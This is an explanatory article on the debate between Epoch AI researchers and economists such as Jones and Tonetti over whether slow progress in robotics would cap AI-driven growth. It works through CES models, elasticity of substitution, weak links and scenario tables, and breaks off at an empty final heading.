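# Would slow progress in robotics hold back AI-driven growth? Epoch AI and the economists

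## The question and the economics behind it

Artificial intelligence is automating computer work faster than manual work. Software agents already write programs and draft reports, while general-purpose robots have developed more slowly. If the gap persists, AI could do everything a remote worker does while most physical work still needs people. In an essay for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, Matthew Barnett asked what would happen to the economy if AI automated remote work and nothing else. Output might multiply because a large share of all tasks would become nearly free, or it might rise somewhat and then stall because physical tasks such as bricklaying would still need people.

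Barnett and two colleagues at Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, think output could multiply. Economists such as Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, think the tasks machines cannot do would limit total output, however cheap the other tasks became. Barnett thinks the American economy will probably expand tenfold. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19% (reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

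Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, traced the disagreement among experts mainly to what they think highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less to how soon they expect it. Faster or slower progress in AI would therefore not settle the disagreement.

The Epoch AI side has since gained a commercial stake in the subject. In April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces and training data for AI agents. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch AI, that the other two would follow within about a month, and that the company would start with white-collar work, which needs no robots. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in their founding statement *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, described explosive growth as the likely result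 of "completely automating labor". That premise includes physical work, so it is much stronger than the one at issue here.

*Remote work* means tasks that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. A *drop-in remote worker* is an AI system that can take over a remote job as a human hire would, without anyone redesigning the job around it. Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast such systems in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay on the coming decade of AI. The standard is demanding. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu distinguished a system that can do most remote tasks from one that can do all of them. Erdil added that travel agents spend little of their working time booking flights, so software that books flights does not replace a travel agent.

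The *robotics lag* is the time between AI being able to do most remote work and there being enough capable robots to do most physical work. A handful of capable prototypes would not change total output. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, lists the difficulty of putting AI into robots among the obstacles to full automation, along with licensing rules and customers who prefer a human.

*Explosive growth* means that world output grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count a year as explosive only if world output exceeds 130% of its highest previous level, so a rebound from a disaster does not qualify. For comparison, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years, a period that included electrification, the car and the computer.

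### Farming and cloth

When machines make an activity much cheaper, its share of the economy can shrink or grow. Barnett gives a historical example of each. In many pre-industrial societies, agriculture made up most of GDP. Mechanisation greatly raised output per farm worker, and agriculture is now 1–2% of the American economy, so further gains in farming add very little to total output. During the Industrial Revolution, powered looms and spinning machines made British cloth far cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that the textile industry's share of the economy grew. Each further improvement therefore added more to total output than the last.

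Farming illustrates the *Baumol effect*, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. As some activities become cheap, spending shifts to those whose productivity has not improved, and this slows overall growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones build the effect into a model of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Machines multiply the supply of automated goods, which lowers their price. If buyers respond weakly to the lower price, they consume more of these goods but spend less on them in total. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

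Neither case applies neatly to AI. Agriculture declined partly because people want only so much food however rich they become, which has nothing to do with how well farm work combines with other work. Britain sold much of its cloth abroad, but the world as a whole has no foreign customers to absorb a glut of cheap remote work. Farming's small share also doesn't mean that mechanising it did little for growth, because the workers who left farming went on to produce other things.

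### How high is the ceiling?

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of remote work falls by 1% relative to the price of other work, firms increase their ratio of remote to other work by σ%. If σ is below 1, this increase is too small to offset the fall in price, so the share of spending that goes to remote work declines, as food's share did. The two inputs are then complements, and the scarce one limits output. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and remote work takes a growing share of spending, as cloth did.

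Barnett puts this into a *CES production function*, a formula that combines inputs into output with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Y is total output. R is the amount of remote work, whether people or AI systems do it, and N is the amount of non-remote work. A is technology, which multiplies everything else. The weight α is the share of income that remote work earns at the outset, when R and N both equal 1. The exponent ρ is σ rewritten to simplify the algebra, and it is negative whenever σ is below 1.

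Suppose remote tasks have a weight of one third, close to Barnett's own estimate of their share of all tasks. Suppose also that A, R and N start at 1, so that output does too, and that σ = 0.5.

1. From σ = 1/(1−ρ) it follows that ρ = 1 − 1/σ = 1 − 2 = −1.
2. With N still at 1, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (1/(3R) + 2/3).
3. Doubling remote work to R = 2 gives Y = 1 / (1/6 + 2/3) = 1.2.
4. Raising it to R = 10 gives Y = 1 / (1/30 + 2/3), or about 1.43.
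5. As R grows without limit, 1/(3R) shrinks to nothing and Y approaches 1 / (2/3) = 1.5.

So an unlimited supply of free remote work would make this economy only 50 per cent larger. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in remote work. The same calculation also illustrates the Baumol effect, as remote work's share of income falls from a third to about half of one per cent by the time R reaches 100.

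For any σ below 1, the ceiling is 1.5 raised to the power σ/(1−σ). That exponent is 1 when σ is 0.5, about 2.3 when σ is 0.7, and 9 when σ is 0.9, so the ceiling rises steeply as σ nears 1. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level. N stays fixed in all but the last column.

| σ | R rises 100-fold | R rises 1,000-fold | R grows without limit | R grows without limit and all displaced remote workers move |
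|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 10 | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| 2 | 16 | 126 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The 38-fold ceiling at σ = 0.9 is somewhat misleading, because even a thousandfold increase in remote work would bring output only a small part of the way there. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but a thousand times as much remote work still yields only ten times the output. Output therefore depends on the supply of AI workers as well as on σ, and that supply depends on chips. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

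The last column allows for *labour reallocation*, the movement of displaced remote workers to tasks that AI cannot yet do. If remote workers are a third of the workforce and all of them move, N rises from 1 to 1.5 and every ceiling rises by half. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same result from a model with many tasks. When a fraction f of tasks resists automation and all labour moves to those tasks, output can rise by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). This is an upper bound, since some displaced workers will not retrain for the remaining tasks. Reallocation still matters. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) find only a small Baumol effect across 65 American industries if labour and capital can move freely between them, or if buyers substitute readily between the industries' products.

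Much of the gap between the two sides comes from their different values of σ. If remote work has a weight of one half and N is fixed, the formula gives Jones's 19% when σ is about 0.2 and a doubling when σ is 0.5. In Jones and Tonetti's account (2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I*), a σ well below 1 makes some tasks *weak links*, meaning essential tasks that limit total output however well the others are done. Barnett thinks σ is probably well above 1. The formula assumes that σ is constant, but nobody has observed an economy absorb a hundredfold increase in remote work, and a value that describes small changes may not hold for one that large.

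### A level gain or lasting growth

Everything in the table is a *level gain*, a one-time rise in output, not a lasting rise in its growth rate. How fast the economy grows during the transition depends on how long the rise takes. Over ten years, a doubling of output means growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise means about 26% a year. When the transition ends, growth falls back to the rate that innovation and population can sustain.

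A large enough level gain could still be explosive while it lasted. Growth of 30% a year for ten years multiplies output almost fourteenfold. If σ is 0.9 and N is fixed, a thousandfold increase in remote work over a decade gives growth of about 19% a year, which would be unprecedented for the world as a whole but is below the 30% threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu give an example in which output rises 100-fold even though σ is only 0.5, but in it machines have taken over nine tenths of all tasks. If only remote work has been automated, roughly two thirds of tasks remain, and the same formula gives a 2.25-fold increase. Their case for a huge level gain at such a low σ therefore assumes that robots can already do most physical work.

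Growth can stay high only if the limit keeps rising, and one way to raise it is to automate the remaining tasks. Today investment can add machines but not workers, so labour becomes scarce and holds output back. As Trammell and Korinek explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), this changes once machines can readily substitute for labour in production generally, including the production of more machines. Output can then be invested in machines that produce more output, and growth speeds up dramatically even without new inventions. GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model that Epoch AI published in 2025, includes a similar loop between AI investment, automation and output.

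If σ is above 1, cheap remote work could keep output rising for as long as R keeps multiplying, even with N fixed. But each addition to R requires more chips, power stations and data centres, which take physical work to build.

The other way is faster innovation. In the CES formula, A multiplies everything inside the brackets, so a rise in A raises both output and its ceiling. AI researchers might raise A much faster than human ones do. Erdil and Besiroglu show how strongly faster innovation and a growing stock of machines could together raise growth in an economy where machines do all the work. Output in that economy is Y = AK^β, where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. An estimate for the American economy, which already allows for new ideas becoming harder to find, is that each 1% of extra research effort eventually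 raises A by about 0.32%. If β and 0.32 add up to more than 1, a 1% increase in both machines and research effort raises output by more than 1%, and reinvesting the extra output makes growth accelerate. This requires β to exceed 0.68, which is a modest condition, since doubling every factory and every worker should roughly double output and would put β near 1.

That calculation assumes that investment can expand every input, but during the robotics lag it cannot expand the supply of human manual labor. Trammell and Korinek are much less confident about the effect of automating research alone. Growth may accelerate if a great many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but it could stay bounded if parts of the research process are hard to speed up.

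## Epoch AI's case that growth could be very fast

Researchers at Epoch AI have made two arguments for very fast growth. In an essay, Barnett considers what automating remote work alone could do, without robots. Erdil, Besiroglu and the researchers who built the GATE model expect growth to come from automating all labour, including physical labour, which would require robots.

### Barnett's estimate for remote work alone

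In his essay for Epoch AI, Barnett first estimated how much work can be done remotely. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and he checked a small random sample by hand. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote. In 2020, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had used the same database to estimate how many whole jobs people could do from home. They found that 37% of American jobs qualified, and that these jobs accounted for about 46% of wages.

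The two results agree less than they seem to, because most jobs mix remote and in-person tasks. GPT-4o labelled all five of the most important tasks as remote in only 13% of occupations. Barnett suspects that the pandemic lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job from home. The choice of figure affects the answer, since the weight α in the CES formula is a share of income, not a count of tasks. With σ at 0.5, an unlimited supply of remote work raises output by about 50% if α is 34% and by 85% if α is 46%, before any displaced workers move to other work.

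Nobody has measured σ between remote and in-person work directly, so Barnett looked for indirect evidence, mainly from the pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett would have expected a much larger fall if the two kinds of work were strong complements, and he attributes much of the actual fall to people who stopped working altogether. When he fitted the CES formula to American data since 2008, he got a σ of 12.9, which he says to take with "a huge grain of salt".

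The pandemic is weak evidence for a high σ. An accountant who starts working from home still does the same tasks, so no remote task has replaced a physical one. Barnett acknowledges that a large share of work may already have been possible to do remotely, and that people went to the office for a small gain in productivity. He thinks the distinction hardly matters, because a larger remote share also means a larger gain from automating it. But it does affect the size of the gain. If σ is 0.5 and half the displaced workers move to other tasks, output could rise tenfold only if at least three quarters of all work were remote. Barnett also concedes that official statistics may have missed a loss of quality, for example when doctors replaced clinic visits with video calls.

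Barnett's second source is a meta-analysis of 682 estimates, from 72 studies, of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most estimates lie between 1 and 3, and correcting for a bias towards publishing low values suggests a value nearer 4. He uses skilled labour as a stand-in for remote labour because both depend more on mental than physical work. The match is loose, because surgeons are skilled but work with their hands, and many call-centre workers have no degree but could work from anywhere.

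He uses 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound, a value economists often use for substitution between food and everything else. A starving person gets little benefit from a refrigerator, but food is not a perfect bottleneck, since richer people buy better food.

Barnett then assumes that half the displaced remote workers find non-remote work and multiplies the supply of remote labour by 100 to 1,000. He says output would double if σ is 0.5 and grow by more than a factor of ten if σ is 10. The table gives the results of his formula for those two values and two in between.

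| σ | Output with 100 times the remote labour | Output with 1,000 times the remote labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 26 | 241 |
| 10 | 31 | 303 |

Once σ is around 4, raising it further changes little, and output depends almost entirely on the number of AI workers. A 31-fold rise in output over a decade means growth of about 41% a year, well past the threshold for explosive growth. Meanwhile, the amount of in-person work, including all building, nursing and cooking, would rise by about a quarter. Setting σ to 10 means assuming that people would accept more of what computers can make in place of almost anything else.

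Barnett estimates that ten billion AI workers would need the equivalent of 250 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then standard, running at full efficiency. He thinks chip production could allow this in the early 2030s. His estimate assumes 10^14 operations a second for each worker. Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure ten times higher, which would require ten times as many chips.

Barnett considers the high-σ scenario more likely. He does not rule out a 100-fold expansion, and he regards his assumption of constant returns to scale as cautious, since a larger economy also produces more inventions. Erdil is more doubtful about substitution. He told Patel that a manufacturer short of aluminium can use another metal, but that it is "much harder" to substitute between remote and in-person work, or between skilled and unskilled work, which are the pairs Barnett bases his high values of σ on.

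### Labour that investment can buy

The wider argument assumes that AI can do both remote and physical work, so it does not depend on a particular value of σ between them. Investment can then increase labour, just as it increases the stock of machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu show how strong this effect could be with a model that has no new inventions in it:

Y = A·L^0.7·K^0.3

L counts human and AI workers together, K is the stock of other capital, and A stays fixed. The economy saves a share s of its output and invests it in more AI workers and capital. Growth settles above 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7). Hardware that could perform 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, cost about $15,000 at the time. At that price, the condition holds for any saving rate above about 20%, which is ordinary by Western standards and low by East Asian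 ones. If the investment takes a few years to be put to use, growth is only slightly slower.

The $15,000 pays for chips and electricity, but an AI worker that lays bricks also needs a body. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman, Epoch AI's director and its head of data, discussed a price of $100,000 to $1 million for a humanoid robot that is still worse than a person at most work. Suppose that two thirds of AI workers each needed a $100,000 body. The average cost of an AI worker would be about $82,000, and the saving rate needed for explosive growth would rise from 20% to about 65%, far above the rate in any large economy. Cheaper robots, or robots that work through the night, would lower the required rate. The model's result therefore depends heavily on AI workers that do physical work becoming nearly as cheap to build as those that do mental work.

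Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Their reasons for not being more confident include regulation and the difficulty of quickly expanding inputs such as land and energy.

Erdil and Barnett took the argument further in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think automating ordinary work matters far more than speeding up research, which many heads of AI companies expect to be the main way AI transforms the economy. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which they put at roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research and development. By their estimate, research spending accounts for about a fifth of the growth in American output per worker-hour since 1988. Most of the rest came from additional capital, better management and learning on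 the job.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could automate research first and everything else later. O*NET lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six. It would suffice for only one of the five most important tasks, which also include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. This somewhat overstates the need for physical work, because the tasks they judged to require more than abstract reasoning include planning and directing studies, much of which a capable remote worker could do. But a laboratory with no one to run the experiments would produce few new drugs, however good its plans. So if robotics lagged, the shortage of physical labour would still hold back research to some extent.

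Erdil and Barnett reject the idea that AI could improve its own software indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips, because research needs experiments as well as ideas. To gauge how strong this bottleneck might be, they cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they say, runaway software progress would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. Barnett's preferred scenario for remote work uses a σ of 10. Both values can be right because they describe different pairs of inputs, but Barnett gives no strong reason why physical work should be so much easier to do without than experiments or machines.

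Erdil told Patel, "You need to scale everything at once." He meant labour, capital and technology, none of which can drive growth alone. If robotics lags, manual labour is the input that fails to scale.

Erdil answers that workers would change jobs. If remote work were automated first, he said, software engineers might become physical workers, at much higher wages than physical workers earn today, and output would rise a good deal even with the tightest possible bottlenecks. With bottlenecks that tight and a third of all work remote, moving all the remote workers into physical jobs would raise output by half, a large gain but far less than a tenfold increase.

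### How GATE produces fast growth

GATE puts AI investment, automation and output into one simulation of the world economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop:

1. The economy spends money on chips and on research into better hardware and software. These increase *effective compute*, meaning raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.
2. Larger training runs increase the share of tasks that AI can do. The default starts at 10% and reaches 100% when a training run uses about 10^36.5 operations' worth of effective compute.
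3. The remaining compute runs "digital workers". The hardest tasks need about a billion times as much computing power per worker as the easiest.
4. A CES formula combines the tasks that people and digital workers perform into a total called effective labour. Output depends on effective labour, with an exponent of 0.65, and on other capital, with an exponent of 0.35.
5. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and new investment so as to make people as well off as possible over time. The investment goes back into step 1.

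Besides automation, GATE models the rising costs the planner faces for expanding chip production too quickly. It holds general technology fixed, so it leaves out one of the main ways AI might speed up growth.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that under the default settings, growth can pass 20% a year once AI is able to do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to be able to do about 50–70% of tasks. They had expected the tasks still done by people to hold growth back more than this.

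They then added three frictions at once. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so do less of it, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With 40% of tasks automated, growth was still 12% a year, close to the fastest in East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth became explosive at around full automation.

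The same default run has world output growing by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this "far too aggressive to be plausible". The *GATE* paper puts recent growth in world output at around 3% a year, less than a seventh of the rate in the run.

Investment is one area where GATE is unrealistic. The model's planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, while the largest announced project was $500 billion. Edelman considers this the model's biggest flaw. She thinks investors spend some multiple of what AI already earns, rather than weighing the distant value of full automation. Epoch AI tells users to treat the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as Epoch AI's forecasts, and to trust the broad patterns more than the numbers.

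### What GATE implies if only remote work is automated

GATE does not model robots. Its tasks differ only in how much computing power they need, so a large enough training run automates plumbing as well as bookkeeping. The paper acknowledges that the difference between cognitive and manual tasks is "likely to be particularly consequential", but explains that including it would have required guesses about robotics, for which good measurements do not exist. The version with a friction for uncertain investors also leaves out this difference. Investors in that version fear that automation might stop at 30% of tasks, but automation always continues past that point.

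The paper's equations allow a rough check on what would happen if it stopped. The exponent ρ is −0.65 by default, which makes σ about 0.6, so Epoch AI's model treats tasks as complements. Barnett, who helped choose the model's settings, prefers a σ far above 1 for remote work.

Assume AI automates a share f of tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them, while people do the rest. If nobody changes tasks, effective labour can rise by at most a factor of (1−f)^(1/ρ). If all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the limit rises by a further factor of 1/(1−f). The first row below sets f to 34%, Barnett's remote share.

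| Share of tasks automated | Most that effective labour can multiply, if nobody moves | The same, if all displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 6.4 | 21 |
| 90% | 35 | 346 |

If other capital stayed fixed, output would rise less than effective labour. In the first row, output would rise by a factor of 1.5 or 2.0, and that factor would approach 1.9 or 2.9 as investment in buildings and equipment caught up. The true gains would be somewhat smaller, because the default run starts with a tenth of tasks already automated.

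So when growth in GATE exceeds 20% a year at 30% automation, the economy is on its way to 50% and then 70% automation. If automation stopped at remote work, even the most generous limit in the first row would allow less than six years of growth at that pace. The acceleration comes from the lower rows of the table, which an economy can reach only by automating physical tasks.

These limits depend on σ, which may not stay constant. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for taking bottlenecks seriously, but warned that many of its results might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy. For instance, AI might first make experienced workers more productive and later replace them.

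### When remote work might be automated

In 2025 Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. Besiroglu expected this about five years earlier. They reasoned that AI had gained a major capability, such as game playing or fluent language, roughly every three years, and that each had taken about a thousandfold increase in computing power. They thought AI still lacked several others, such as the ability to keep a long project on course. Besiroglu thought computing power could grow only another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold before chips and power stations took up a sizeable share of world output.

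Later that year Sevilla and Edelman gave dates about a decade earlier than Erdil's. For AI that can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people, one estimated 2034 and the other 2035, with the second estimate ranging from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. AI's rapid progress in mathematics since then would probably not persuade Erdil and Besiroglu that their dates were too late. They told Patel that machines tend to master first what people find hardest, such as chess and advanced mathematics, and that success at such tasks is a poor guide to how soon machines can do an ordinary job.

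If AI doesn't automate remote work until the 2040s, robotics has two decades to catch up, and there may be hardly any lag between the two. Sevilla and Edelman do expect a lag. In their central scenario, large-scale robot building starts around 2035 and takes about three years to produce hundreds of millions of robots or more. Until then, growth might be about 10% a year. One of them thought 30% growth would be impossible without robots, since only about 30% of work is remote. The other was less sure, and suggested that AI could guide unskilled people through skilled manual jobs by phone or headset, which would make it much easier for displaced workers to move into those jobs.

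Growth of 10% a year for three years raises output by a third. Output could rise that much even in Barnett's pessimistic scenario, where σ is 0.5, so this forecast depends on the robots arriving on time rather than on remote work being a good substitute for physical work.

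## The economists' case that unautomated tasks limit growth

Barnett's largest estimates require σ to stay near 10 while AI multiplies the supply of remote work a hundredfold or more. But σ may fall as remote work becomes abundant, and it may already be well below 1.

### Why a high σ might not last

A critic who replied to Barnett's essay in March 2025 imagined an economy with two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Both firms need some remote work and some physical work and can't easily substitute one for the other, but their customers switch easily between the two products. The economy's overall σ is a weighted average of these low and high elasticities. At first the customers' high elasticity gets most of the weight, and σ is close to 10. As remote work gets cheaper, customers buy more accounting and less bricklaying, until there is little bricklaying left to switch away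 from. Then the accountants' need for physical work limits output, and σ falls below 1.

How far output can rise depends on how much physical work accounting needs. Suppose accounting starts with 34% of all spending.

- If physical work makes up 1% of accounting's costs and 99% of bricklaying's, it makes up about 66% of costs overall. Accounting needs so little of it that moving nearly all of it there lets output rise about 50-fold.
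- If physical work makes up 25% of accounting's costs and 75% of bricklaying's, it makes up 58% of costs overall. Moving all of it into accounting lets output rise by a factor of at most 58/25, or about 2.3.

Since σ starts near 10 in both cases, we could not tell which economy we live in by measuring it today. The figure of 2.3 is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because the example assumes that firms combine remote and physical work in almost fixed proportions, and over a decade many firms would redesign how they work.

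The pandemic evidence has further problems. The tasks that went remote in 2020 were the easiest to move, so they are a poor guide to the rest. Government stimulus also supported output that year, which made the switch to remote work look less damaging than it was.

The true value may be lower than even Barnett's cautious 0.5, which comes from research on food that largely assumed it. Studies of how easily industries can swap one purchased input for another often find values much closer to zero.

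### How weak links work

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy depends on a fixed set of essential tasks, such as tilling the soil or fitting a windscreen. Either people or capital (machines and software) can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Growth then works as follows:

1. Machines improve faster than people do, so on one task after another the cost of using a machine falls to the cost of using a worker.
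2. Firms switch to the machine at that point. The switch itself saves nothing, because the two costs are equal.
3. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving.
4. Because the tasks are complements, the Baumol effect makes further improvements in the machines add less and less, unless firms keep automating new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti used this model to estimate how much automation contributed to American growth. Between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain, rose by 1.2% a year in the private business sector. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They calculate that at least 87% of the productivity growth would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving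 at the tasks they already did.

A long robotics lag would resemble this frozen economy. AI would keep getting better at remote tasks, but people would still do the physical ones.

The 87% figure depends on how many tasks firms had automated at each date, and there are no official statistics on this. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation proceeded at half that pace, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation drove most growth. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link' in our results so far".

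Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3. Most studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit because part of that substitution comes from firms automating whole tasks. They also note that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if σ were below 1. In the late 1990s, however, that share rose while computing power was also growing quickly. Neither piece of evidence compares remote work with physical work, the comparison that matters here.

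### What infinite software would be worth

Jones illustrates weak links by asking what would happen if software became free and unlimited. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and by his calculation the country would be "just 2% richer". This is the ceiling formula from the earlier CES example, with *s* as the automated share of the economy:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, automating 2% of the economy multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level for software, for Barnett's 34% remote share, and for an economy where only 5% of work still needs people.

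| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 34% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The two sides get the same answer when they use the same share and σ. With a 34% share and σ at 0.5, the result is a 1.5-fold rise, as in Barnett's cautious case before any displaced workers change jobs.

The software example is correct, but it covers only what the economy now spends on software. A drop-in remote worker would also do work that firms now pay people to do. Jones and Tonetti therefore consider a larger case, in which AI does half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP, and can do unlimited amounts of it. With σ at 0.3, they find that GDP rises by 18%.

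That result assumes everything else stays fixed, including the number of people in the remaining jobs. If all the displaced workers moved into those jobs, and investment made capital grow as fast as output, output could rise about 2.7-fold with the same σ of 0.3. A rise that large would take years and require a huge number of people to change careers. Even so, 18% is a low estimate of how much automating half of all paid work could eventually raise output.

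### Two simulations

These examples automate a fixed share of the economy all at once. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation continues. Better machines raise output, and some of the extra output pays for research, which improves machines further. The figures have changed between drafts, and those below come from Version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 incomes are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. In the January draft, that gain was 19%.

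In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Shortly before 2060, growth becomes so fast that income in the model reaches infinity. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones showed a version of this scenario in which growth reaches 13% where Version 0.4 has just under 10%.

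The second simulation assumes that all machines, including those that lay bricks and wire houses, improve as quickly as computers, so it is not a forecast for an economy where robotics lags. If only the machines doing remote work improved that quickly, the tasks left to people would limit output much sooner.

Even the slow simulation can lead to fast growth in the very long run. The outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly ideas, automation and output reinforce one another. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φn/(1−Φ) if it is below 1, where n is the population growth rate. The historical data give a Φ of 0.95, so with the population growing by 1% a year, economic growth would eventually reach 19%. A Φ of 0.90 would give only 9%. This difference in Φ has little effect on the next 50 years, because the economy approaches its long-run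 growth rate so slowly.

All this assumes that machines eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti also ran a version in which machines can never do about 3% of tasks. Growth in that version eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they set at 0.5% a year. For the first 75 years of the slow simulation, however, the two versions are almost indistinguishable. It is therefore hard to judge from past growth whether some tasks will always need people.

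### Acemoglu's low estimate

In 2024, MIT economist Daron Acemoglu produced one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti report that he expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over ten years.

Acemoglu's figure is so low because he expected AI to take on few tasks in that decade and to save only a modest amount on each, not because of weak links. His method multiplies the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the proportion of those costs that AI saves, which is accurate for small changes whatever the value of σ. He was not estimating what would happen if AI could do every remote job.

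*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such assumptions matter. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September. The paper sets σ at 0.5 and assumes no rapid progress in robotics, so AI automates only work in what it calls cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). The table shows its three scenarios for 2030.

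| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The modest scenario is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. The extreme scenario assumes no robots and a σ that Barnett considers pessimistic, and growth still reaches half the threshold for explosive growth. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, but they show that growth can be very fast for several years despite weak links, as long as output is still well below its ceiling.

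Part of the reason is that their ceiling is high. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of American workers, while Barnett estimates that 34% of tasks can be done remotely. If AI did all the cognitive work at no cost, every displaced worker moved to the remaining work and capital kept pace, output could rise about sevenfold at σ = 0.5. With Barnett's share, it could rise only about 2.3-fold. But the 62% overstates how much work can be done remotely, because it includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants, who do much of their work in person.

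The extreme scenario also relies on rapid investment. By 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The model does not distinguish data centres from other capital, or account for whether there would be enough electricians and builders to expand it so quickly. Faster research contributes very little. The stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

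Their data on job changes give less reason to expect displaced workers to fill the physical jobs. Between 2010 and 2019, only 19% of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work took a job outside those occupations, and among managers and professionals the share was about 10%. Both figures are far below the half that Barnett assumes. Higher wages would lead more people to switch than in the past, but in the extreme scenario 18% of cognitive workers are still unemployed in 2030.

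### Weak links other than physical work

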